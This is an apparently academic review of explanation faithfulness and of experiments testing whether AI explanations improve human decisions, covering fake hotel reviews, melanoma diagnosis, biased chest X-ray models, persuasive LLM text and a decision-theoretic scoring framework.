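Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that an explanation that helps people predict a model does not necessarily describe the model accurately. How well people perform with an explanation depends partly on how convincing they find it and how good the model is. They accepted that usefulness is worth measuring, but not as a measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to people, and from utility, which is how much it helps them do something.

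The argument is particularly strong for assisted decisions, where a persuasive but made-up explanation can raise people's scores just by making them agree more often with an accurate model. That can't happen in a simulation test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, because agreeing that the model is right doesn't help anyone predict when it will be wrong.

Chen and colleagues instead treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. Researchers often measure faithfulness by training a second model to predict the first one's outputs from its explanations. If faithfulness means that some predictor can do this, simulatability adds the requirement that the predictor be human.

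One test of these positions is an explanation that is true but unusable, such as a neural network's full list of weights. The weights determine everything the network computes, yet nobody can read millions of numbers and predict the output. Chen and colleagues use this example themselves, and it is consistent with both positions because the weights are faithful but people can't simulate the model with them. Arora and colleagues' linear model is close to a real case, since people saw its actual weights and still could not predict its output. So when people fail a simulation test, the explanation may be false or just too hard to use.

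A false explanation can still help people predict a model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to people with short credit histories, but someone explains that it refuses people under 25. Most people under 25 have short histories, so anyone who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. The explanation would therefore score well in a test on ordinary applicants, although it names the wrong cause. A counterfactual test could expose the mistake by changing a refused applicant's age from 23 to 40 while keeping the same short credit history. The explanation implies that the model will now approve the applicant, but the model still refuses.

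Better-chosen edits therefore bring prediction closer to faithfulness, but the two can still differ. Merge sort and insertion sort put any list into the same order, so someone who mistakes a program's merge sort for insertion sort will predict its output correctly however the list is edited. If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model computed, this explanation is unfaithful but perfectly predictive, so simulatability cannot be a special case of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues' position holds only if faithfulness means accuracy about outputs alone.

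For some purposes, an explanation only needs to predict the model's outputs correctly. The linear imitation of BERT adds up fixed weights for words, which is not how BERT works. But it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of new reviews, and people learned from it how to change BERT's verdicts. An auditor who only wants to know whom the bank will refuse may also be satisfied with a false explanation that predicts well. But the auditor needs the true cause if the applicants change, for instance when the bank starts to lend to recent immigrants, many of whom are over 25 and have no credit history in the country.

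Some researchers still treat prediction as a measure of faithfulness, using language models as the predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps a separate model predict the first model's answers to related questions, and finds a benefit for every model tested. It also reports that models have an advantage over outside observers in explaining themselves. These results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models behave. They don't show that the explanations describe the models' computation, since an explanation can be wrong about the computation and still help predict the answers.

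Measures that leave out prediction have problems too. In one common test, researchers insert a word that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions that word. Critics object that this checks only whether the model's outputs are consistent. Sun trained language models to score better on particular measures of how faithful their step-by-step reasoning is, and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction is sound, but researchers who accept it have no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

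## Fake hotel reviews and product reviews: explanations shown beside an AI's answer

Most people who use an AI system can see its answer, so they have to decide whether to accept it rather than predict what it will be. Two experiments with online reviews tested whether explanations improve these decisions. In one, the AI was far more accurate than its users, and explanations raised their accuracy by up to ten percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by seven. In the other, the AI and its users were about equally accurate, and explanations made almost no difference.

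### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had written the fakes. The AI was a linear model that classified 87% of the test reviews correctly.

Each group had 80 people. Everyone judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews with the correct answers. One group saw only the review. Two groups saw it with the model's ten most heavily weighted words highlighted, either all in one colour or in shades of blue that were darkest for the heaviest words. The highlights didn't show whether a word pointed to "genuine" or "deceptive", because that could have revealed the AI's answer. Another group saw two similar reviews below the one being judged, one labelled genuine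 and the other deceptive.

People who had this help without the AI's answer did only slightly better than people with no help, who were right 51.1% of the time. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the practice reviews. One of these was a fake review with many highlights on the word "my", and a participant reported looking for "my" and "I" in the reviews that followed.

The remaining groups saw the AI's answer, and most of them also saw one addition:

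| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and random highlights | about 69% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The AI's answer helped every group that saw it, so there was augmentation. There was no synergy, because no group scored higher than the 87% or so that people would have scored by accepting every answer.

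### Which control the gains use

People who saw the answer with shaded highlights scored 21 points higher than people with no help, but about half of that gain came from the answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data to isolate the explanations' effect. Their paper also estimates how much anyone could gain in principle, but these differences describe what people did:

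| Added to the AI's answer | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shaded highlights | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random highlights | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Guo and colleagues define the effect by comparing two groups that both see the AI's answer, and the original averages confirm that they used this control. Accuracy averaged 61.9% with the answer alone, 72.5% with shaded highlights added and 69.7% with similar reviews added, which gives gains of 10.6 and 7.8 points. Compared with people who had no help, the gains would have been about twice as large.

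People who saw the highlights did better than the answer-only group, but that group is a fairly weak control because it received nothing in place of the explanation.

### What the random highlights show

The random highlights covered as many words as the real ones, but the words were chosen at random. They contained no information about how the model had reached its answer, yet they produced about two thirds of the gain. Highlighting the right words can therefore account for at most three or four of the ten points.

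Even that remainder is uncertain, because the difference between real and random highlights has a p-value of 0.03 to 0.04 only if all 1,600 answers in each group count as independent. Each person gave 20 of those answers, so the true p-value is probably higher. The similar reviews, which took people the longest to read, beat random highlights by only about a point.

Lai and Tan nevertheless conclude that people got useful information from the real highlights. Their evidence is that people gave the same answer as the AI on 78.7% of reviews with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones (p < 0.001). That calculation also appears to treat every answer as independent. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the p-value rises to about 0.04.

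A bigger problem is that people can agree with an AI more often without understanding it any better. Suppose people accept a share *r* of the AI's right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Since the AI was right on 87% of reviews,

*agreement = 0.87r + 0.13w*

*accuracy = 0.87r + 0.13(1 − w)*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.13(2*w* − 1), so the published averages are enough to work out both shares:

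| Highlights beside the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 74% | about 67% |
| Real | about 79% | about 74% |

With real highlights, people accepted more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones. The real highlights seem to have increased people's trust in the AI rather than their ability to spot its mistakes, perhaps because they fell on more relevant-looking words. However, the AI was wrong on only about 210 of the 1,600 answers in each group, so the figures for wrong answers could easily be off by six points or more.

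Random highlights might still be useful. Coloured words might make people read more carefully, which would be a real benefit of highlighting, though not of explaining. Or highlights of any kind might make people trust the AI more because it looks as if it has reasons. Under Michie's standard, applied to assisted decisions, the gain counts either way. But designers need to know the cause, because more careful reading should help people with almost any AI, while more trust helps only if people have been rejecting too many right answers.

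The evidence favours the explanation that random highlights made people trust the AI more over the explanation that they made people more careful. More careful people should have caught more of the AI's mistakes. But people who saw only the AI's answer accepted at most 66% of its wrong answers, and people who also saw random highlights accepted about 67%, so there is no sign that the highlights helped them catch mistakes. The 66% limit follows from the first group's accuracy and Lai and Tan's finding that every group accepted right answers more often than wrong ones.

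Lai and Tan also told some people, falsely, that the AI was about 50% accurate, no better than chance. These people still scored significantly higher than people who saw the AI's answer with no such statement. When the statement added that the AI was right 5 out of 10 times, people's accuracy fell by about seven points and the advantage disappeared. A statement about the AI's accuracy doesn't draw attention to any particular word in a review, so it presumably worked by making the AI seem more trustworthy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes several experiments by other researchers that found similar effects with empty explanations, including one in which they strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

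### An AI no better than its users

Trusting the AI more improved accuracy in the hotel experiment because people had little ability to spot fake reviews themselves. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, also concluded from the hotel data that people relied too little on an AI that was much better than they were.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) thought this was a general weakness of the research. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they collected eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help, and argued that the AI would have done better alone in every one. They therefore designed a test in which always following the AI would not make people more accurate. Crowdworkers labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. Pilot participants had been right on 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews, so the researchers chose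 reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time.

To see why equal accuracy matters, consider the cases in which a person working alone would have disagreed with the AI. Berger and colleagues model assisted decisions this way, on the assumption that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. If people and the AI also make their mistakes independently, the two tasks compare as follows, using the unaided accuracy of 82% that Bansal and colleagues found for beer reviews in the main experiment:

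| Out of 100 reviews | Hotel reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 43 | 15 |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 7 | 13 |
| Score if the person always sides with the AI | 87 | 84 |
| Score if the person tosses a coin in every disagreement | 69 | 83 |
| Score if the person settles every disagreement correctly | 94 | 97 |

For hotel reviews, a person who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI would raise their score from 51 to 69, about what people achieved with random highlights. People could therefore have reached that score without being able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. For beer reviews, tossing a coin would add only one point and always siding with the AI would add two, so a large gain is possible only if people can tell when the AI is right.

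Synergy is possible without equal accuracy, as the possible score of 94 for hotel reviews shows, but equal accuracy makes synergy easier to observe and prevents people from getting a high score just by accepting the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

About 100 people took part in each condition, and all of them learned after every review whether they had been right. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's answer with a percentage that showed how confident it was. The other groups saw the answer, the confidence and one of four kinds of explanation:

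- highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, chosen by LIME
- highlights for both possible answers, in different colours
- "adaptive" highlights, which covered both answers when the AI's confidence was low and only its own answer when confidence was high
- adaptive highlights on phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which beats both the AI's 84% and the 82% of people working alone. This is synergy, and it didn't require an explanation. With highlights for the AI's answer added, accuracy was 88%. Guo and colleagues give the following differences from the group that saw the answer and confidence:

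| Explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the AI's answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Highlights for both answers | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive highlights | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Adaptive highlights picked by hand | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These null results are more informative than most of those in earlier experiments because the 95% intervals extend only about a point on either side. The intervals look slightly too narrow, since the spread of scores that Bansal and colleagues report for beer reviews implies about 1.6 points on either side, but even that width would rule out a gain of five points. Only the interval for beer reviews with highlights for both answers excludes zero (−0.03 to −0.01). This may be a small harm, though one such result among eight comparisons is weak evidence.

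The hotel and product-review experiments differed in the AI's advantage over people and in their controls, so their results don't show that explanations work for hotels but not for beer. The hotel control was the AI's answer alone, whereas the product-review control included the AI's confidence, which already gives people a reason to accept some answers and doubt others. One participant reported accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. In the hotel experiment, a single sentence about the AI's accuracy helped at least as much as the highlights, and no participant saw both together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test random highlights in the product-review experiment, so we can't tell whether those would have had the same effect as real ones.

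### Accepting right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This was true for the beer reviews and for a third task, which used questions from a law-school admission test. People did better with highlights or a written argument for the AI's answer when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

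Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews, so this adds about 0.8 points to overall accuracy, which is nearly all of the +0.01 in the reanalysis. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to ignore it. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers.

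In general, if the AI is right on a share *s* of cases and people choose between two answers,

*change in accuracy = s × change in r − (1 − s) × change in w*

The effect of an explanation therefore depends on how many right and wrong answers people were accepting before they saw it. The table uses invented figures for 100 cases, with the AI right on 84 and wrong on 16:

| What the explanation does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
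|---|---|---|---|
| Raises trust in people who had rejected many right answers | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Raises trust in people who already accepted most right answers | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Makes people doubt every answer equally | −21 | −4 | −17 |
| Makes people doubt mainly the wrong answers | −2 | −5 | +3 |

The first row is like the hotel experiment, and the second is roughly what happened with beer reviews. An explanation meant to reduce overreliance has to achieve something like the last row, where the number of wrong answers that people accept falls by more than the number of right ones. This is hard because the AI gives many more right answers than wrong ones. When it is right on 84% of cases, accepting one percentage point fewer of its right answers cancels out the gain from accepting about five points fewer of its wrong ones.

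Bansal and colleagues designed adaptive highlights to make people think twice when the AI was unsure. The 25 reviews on which it was least confident included 7 of its 8 mistakes, but also 18 right answers. If people doubted all 25 answers equally, they would reject 18 right answers for every 7 mistakes they caught. People did agree with the AI less often on these reviews, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

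Accuracy can also stay about the same while people's behaviour changes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people seemed to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes when its recommendations came with predicted outcomes. Accuracy ranged only from 65.5% to 66.9% across the three conditions, so a trial that measured only accuracy would have missed the apparent increase in overreliance.

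*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the hotel data and found that telling people the AI was 87% accurate did more than the highlights to help them decide when to rely on it. The accuracy statement was the same for every review, so people presumably combined it with how sure they felt about their own answer.

### A control that separates content from trust

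An experiment could separate trust from the other possible causes by balancing the reviews so that the AI is right on exactly half of them, as Hase and Bansal did in their prediction tests. Extra trust in all the AI's answers then can't raise accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used this design for science and mathematics problems, with four right and four wrong AI answers per person. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) came close with hotel reviews, where the AI was wrong on 8 of 20.

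A test of the highlights would show three groups the AI's answers for such a balanced set of reviews, with real highlights, random highlights or no highlights. If random highlights raised accuracy, the likely cause would be closer attention. If only real highlights raised it, their content would explain the gain. If neither did, the gain in the original experiment probably came from trust in the AI. A fourth group, which Lai and Tan didn't have, would see random highlights without the AI's answers, to test the effect of attention alone.

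The meaningless highlights should also look plausible. Random ones often fall on words like "the", and people may notice that they make no sense. A fairer placebo would highlight words that seem relevant but have little weight in the model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a similar placebo, giving some people an explanation that a language model had written for a different case. Participants judged how large a model's error was, and were right 45.0% of the time with no written explanation, 45.8% with one for the wrong case and 47.9% with the correct one. With 240 answers in each of the two explanation groups, the two-point advantage of the correct explanation has a margin of error of about nine points. The content of the hotel highlights may have added about three points. As in the used-car example, reliably detecting that difference would take about three times as many people per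 group as Lai and Tan had.

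## Skin lesions, visual puzzles and persuasive text: more confidence without more accuracy

The hotel experiment showed people's trust in the AI only indirectly, through how often they agreed with it. Other researchers score people's answers and also ask how confident they are and how much they trust the AI. Explanations often raised confidence, trust or agreement without clearly improving accuracy, although one experiment with logic questions was an exception.

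### Dermatologists and melanoma

Melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, is hard to tell from a harmless mole in its early stages. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists already use. It looks for features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the features and outlines them on the image.

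The study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each diagnosed the same 15 images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with both the diagnosis and its explanation, with at least two weeks between rounds.

| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
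| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a person identifies correctly. The AI's diagnosis added about six points, and the explanation added 0.9, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The extra agreement with the AI was statistically significant across all diagnoses, but not for the wrong ones alone.

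Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both highly significant. These figures overstate the changes. The published averages imply that, on ten-point scales, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The researchers presumably calculated a percentage change for every image and averaged the results, which exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

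In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, explanations did improve diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% with an explanation added (p = 0.013). They suggest that the result differed from the earlier study's because the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, the AI was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation.

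The two results may not differ much. Judging by the p-values, the explanation's effect was somewhere between −1 and +3 points in the earlier study and between about +0.5 and +5 in the later one, so a true gain of one to three points would fit both. However, everyone in both studies saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already diagnosed, so any benefit from seeing a lesion again would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were. This makes the later study's gain less certain, but it can't explain why the earlier study found none.

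A third group of doctors showed a pattern like the original study's. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Warning clinicians about a biased model

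Explanations that help only a little on average could still be useful if they protected people from a model's worst mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this review works when the model is badly biased.

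The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. After two cases without AI, everyone saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations.

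The explanations were heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age but not of pneumonia.

Clinicians working without AI were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

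| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points, which was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to +7.2). If they had worked as intended, clinicians would have seen that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, ignored its prediction, and recovered most of the 11.3 points. The interval allows for some protection but excludes a full recovery.

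Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the faults to be obvious and were surprised that the heatmaps seemed to make no difference. But to use a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that the model may be picking up age, and then discount a prediction that might still be correct. A heatmap that accurately shows what the model relies on could still leave most of that work to a busy reader.

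### Revealing the answer before the explanation

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation within a single decision. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece from eight options. For each puzzle they answered three times and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time:

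| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy but not confidence. The explanation, either a heatmap or a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised confidence (p = 0.010) but not accuracy.

Staged disclosure isolates the explanation's effect because each person's last two answers are to the same puzzle, with the same AI answer, and only the explanation is new. Differences in ability or puzzle difficulty therefore cancel out.

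The design doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having more time and another chance to answer, because no group had those without an explanation. Students who had already committed to an answer twice might also have been reluctant to change it, in which case the study would understate how much an explanation helps when shown at the start.

The students read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, a rough average for two AI systems. The AI was right much less often when a student's initial answer differed from its own. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 such cases, and their published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 and wrong in 98. After seeing the AI's answer, students were right in 70 of the 108 cases and 33 of the 98. After reading the explanation, they were right in 67 and 33. There is therefore no sign that the explanations helped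 students catch the AI's mistakes, though a net loss of three correct answers isn't evidence of harm either.

Twenty-seven people is a small sample, and the researchers hadn't calculated how many they needed. They then ran an experiment with 100 students, in which separate groups of 20 saw different kinds of help and answered once. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding a text, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference, but with groups of 20, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

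### When explanations did help

Cohen and colleagues' last experiment used questions from a law-school admission test, and here the explanations helped a great deal. Eighty students each answered ten questions and could see ChatGPT-5's answer to each one. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
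|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over its answers alone, which easily meets Michie's standard for assisted decisions. Greater trust in the AI cannot explain this gain, because students who saw the explanations also corrected more of its wrong answers. Their accuracy of 72.5% was also higher than the AI's 60%. The experiment can't prove synergy because it had no group working without AI, but unaided students seem very unlikely to have scored above 72.5% when those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%.

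Bansal and colleagues had found no such gain on questions from the same test, using the expert explanations that Cohen and colleagues later borrowed. The newer model may have written better explanations. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that a verbal argument suits a verbal problem, whereas in the visual puzzles people had to translate the text back into shapes.

The main weakness is that the improvement in catching mistakes depends on only four questions. If ChatGPT-5's arguments for two of its wrong answers happened to have obvious flaws, students might have spotted those flaws without being any better at catching its mistakes in general. The study is well worth repeating with many more questions, since this is one of the largest benefits of an explanation in any of these experiments.

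### Making the explanation more persuasive

Language models can also make the same case more or less forcefully. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict, from descriptions of individuals, either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

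The style made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). But each person made only 20 scored decisions, so luck alone would move individual scores by about ten points. With 80 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a two- or three-point difference between conditions.

People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase was smaller with persuasive text and seemed to shrink further with the extreme version, possibly because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it, which helps explain why people who saw explanations didn't score noticeably higher, even though they followed a fairly accurate AI more often.

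Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people were more accurate than the AI on the cases they saw:

| Shown with the prediction | People who beat the AI (of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 25 | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 | 23.8% |

Fewer people beat the AI after reading persuasive text, but the differences were not significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because anyone who follows every prediction ties with the AI and so doesn't beat it. If an explanation made everyone rely on the AI completely, nobody would beat it, even if everyone who had been doing worse than the AI improved.

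### Letting people correct the model

An explanation can also let people intervene. A *concept bottleneck model* identifies features that people have names for, then bases its answer on those features. A model for skin disease might report "plaque" and "scale" before giving a diagnosis. If the user thinks the model is wrong about the plaque, they can correct it with a slider, and the diagnosis updates.

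Earlier tests had shown that such models become more accurate when a program replaces their mistaken concepts with the true ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested whether the same happens when people make the corrections. Twelve dermatology experts diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The blackjack model's concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card.

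Blackjack players who made corrections were not significantly more accurate than those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195) or those without sliders (p = 0.27). Showing the concepts did seem to help. Players using the more accurate of two models averaged 91.0% when they saw the concepts and 84.6% when they didn't. Across both models, the difference had a p-value of 0.042, but the test was one-sided and each group had only about 13 players.

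The players also agreed with the model more often on moves where they had made corrections (86.7%) than on other moves (77.1%). Since their accuracy had not clearly improved, Furby and colleagues concluded that corrections could lead people to trust the model too much. But their measure counts a match with *any* of the model's suggestions, including those it made after a correction. When players made corrections, they agreed with its original suggestion 76.7% of the time, almost the same as on other moves. The extra agreement may therefore mean that the corrections changed the model's suggestion to the move the player already preferred, which is not overtrust.

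Furby and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the dermatology experts. When the experts made no corrections, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of cases, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they did make corrections, they agreed with its original diagnosis on 65.6%. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. However, the experts chose which cases to correct, presumably those where the model already looked wrong. Also, people agreeing with a model about as often as it is right is useful only if they agree in the cases where it is right. The experts' own accuracy hardly differed between those who made corrections (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%), though 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

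The corrections had little effect partly because only 14 of the experts' 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. The model weighted the concepts differently than the experts might have expected, so an expert could correct a mistake without changing the diagnosis.

### Why confidence can't replace accuracy

Confidence and trust depend on more than whether an answer is right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists rated their trust in the AI at an average of 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the AI had picked out the same features as the dermatologist. It is reasonable to trust a colleague who reasons as you do, but an AI trained on dermatologists' annotations may well make the same mistakes as a dermatologist, and a familiar explanation then makes the shared mistake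 look right.

Designers also can't reliably tell from satisfaction ratings alone which explanations improve performance. In the law-school experiment, people rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest for clarity and trust, and those explanations did produce the best scores. But people who saw probabilities scored 8.5 points lower than people who saw expert explanations, even though they reported slightly more trust (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5).

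This doesn't make confidence worthless. Confidence is *calibrated* when people are right more often on the answers they feel surer about, and calibrated confidence tells them when to get help. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 lesions, gets 70 right, and asks for a second opinion whenever they are unsure. The specialist who gives it is right 90% of the time. In this invented example, the doctor's own accuracy is the same in every row, but the patients' results are very different:

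| Effect of the explanation | Sure (and right) | Unsure (and right) | Right after second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 (42) | 50 (28) | 87 |
| Raises confidence in most answers | 80 (58) | 20 (12) | 76 |
| Improves calibration | 50 (48) | 50 (22) | 93 |

The doctor would score the same on a test of accuracy with any of these explanations. Their average confidence would be highest with the explanation that stops them asking for help with lesions they have misjudged, and so leads to the most mistakes. To detect the benefit of better calibration, researchers have to compare confidence on right and wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues examined the relationship between confidence and accuracy, and found no evidence that explanations changed it much. The average increases in confidence in the skin-lesion and puzzle experiments can't show whether calibration improved, because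 they combine right and wrong answers.

Confidence might also have affected treatment without changing the skin-lesion accuracy scores. Dermatologists who diagnosed a mole could recommend either removing it or leaving it, and Chanda and colleagues counted both as the same diagnosis. If an explanation gave a dermatologist well-founded confidence to leave a harmless mole alone, the patient would avoid surgery but the accuracy score would stay the same. If the confidence was misplaced, the dermatologist might leave a melanoma that they would otherwise have removed as a precaution.

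## Explanations valued by the decisions they improve: a decision-theoretic proposal

Accuracy treats all right answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, so it counts removing a harmless mole as just as bad as leaving a cancerous one. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the experiments with hotel and product reviews, propose scoring every possible result of a specific decision and valuing an explanation by how much it improves that decision. They also estimate how much improvement the task allows, so that researchers can tell a weak explanation from a task that left little room for improvement.

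### A decision as a scored task

Their main example is a physician who has to decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. A decision task like this has four parts:

- The *states* are the possible facts that matter and that the physician doesn't know. Here the patient either has the disease or doesn't.
- The *actions* are the options, which are to do the biopsy or not.
- The *utility* is a score for each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy scores a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.
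- The *prior* is how likely each state is before the physician learns anything about this patient.

With a constant of 0.5, a biopsy is worth doing if the probability of disease is above 50%. For a less invasive procedure the constant might be 0.1, and the threshold would fall to 10%.

Sending a sick patient home scores the same as sending a healthy one home, which may seem odd but doesn't affect the value of information. If both actions scored 0.3 less whenever the patient was sick, every physician's average would fall by the same amount, so the differences between them would stay the same.

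### Three quantities

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each state occurs with each piece of information, updates beliefs correctly and always chooses the best action. *R(V)* is this reasoner's average utility after seeing information *V*. *R(∅)* is the reasoner's average utility with only the prior, which means making the same choice for every patient. *X* is everything the physician can see about a case, and *A* is the decision the physician makes without an explanation.

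| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Potential gain | *R(X) − R(∅)* | The most that anyone could gain by using the information about each case |
| Unused gain | *R(X) − R(A)* | The part of this that people's decisions don't already capture |
| Measured effect | *B − B₀* | People's actual average utility with the explanation, minus their average without it |

The measured effect is the explanatory effect from the start of this report, scored by utility, with a comparison group that sees the same case and AI answer. The potential gain depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation.

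In an invented example, 30 of 100 patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and 24 of those 30 have the disease. Of the 70 patients without a shadow, 6 have the disease. The physician notices half the shadows without an explanation and two thirds with an explanation that outlines them.

| Who decides | Biopsies | Sick patients among them | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner with only the prior | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
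| Physician without the explanation | 15 | 12 | 0.545 |
| Physician with the explanation | 20 | 16 | 0.560 |
| Ideal reasoner who sees the X-rays | 30 | 24 | 0.590 |

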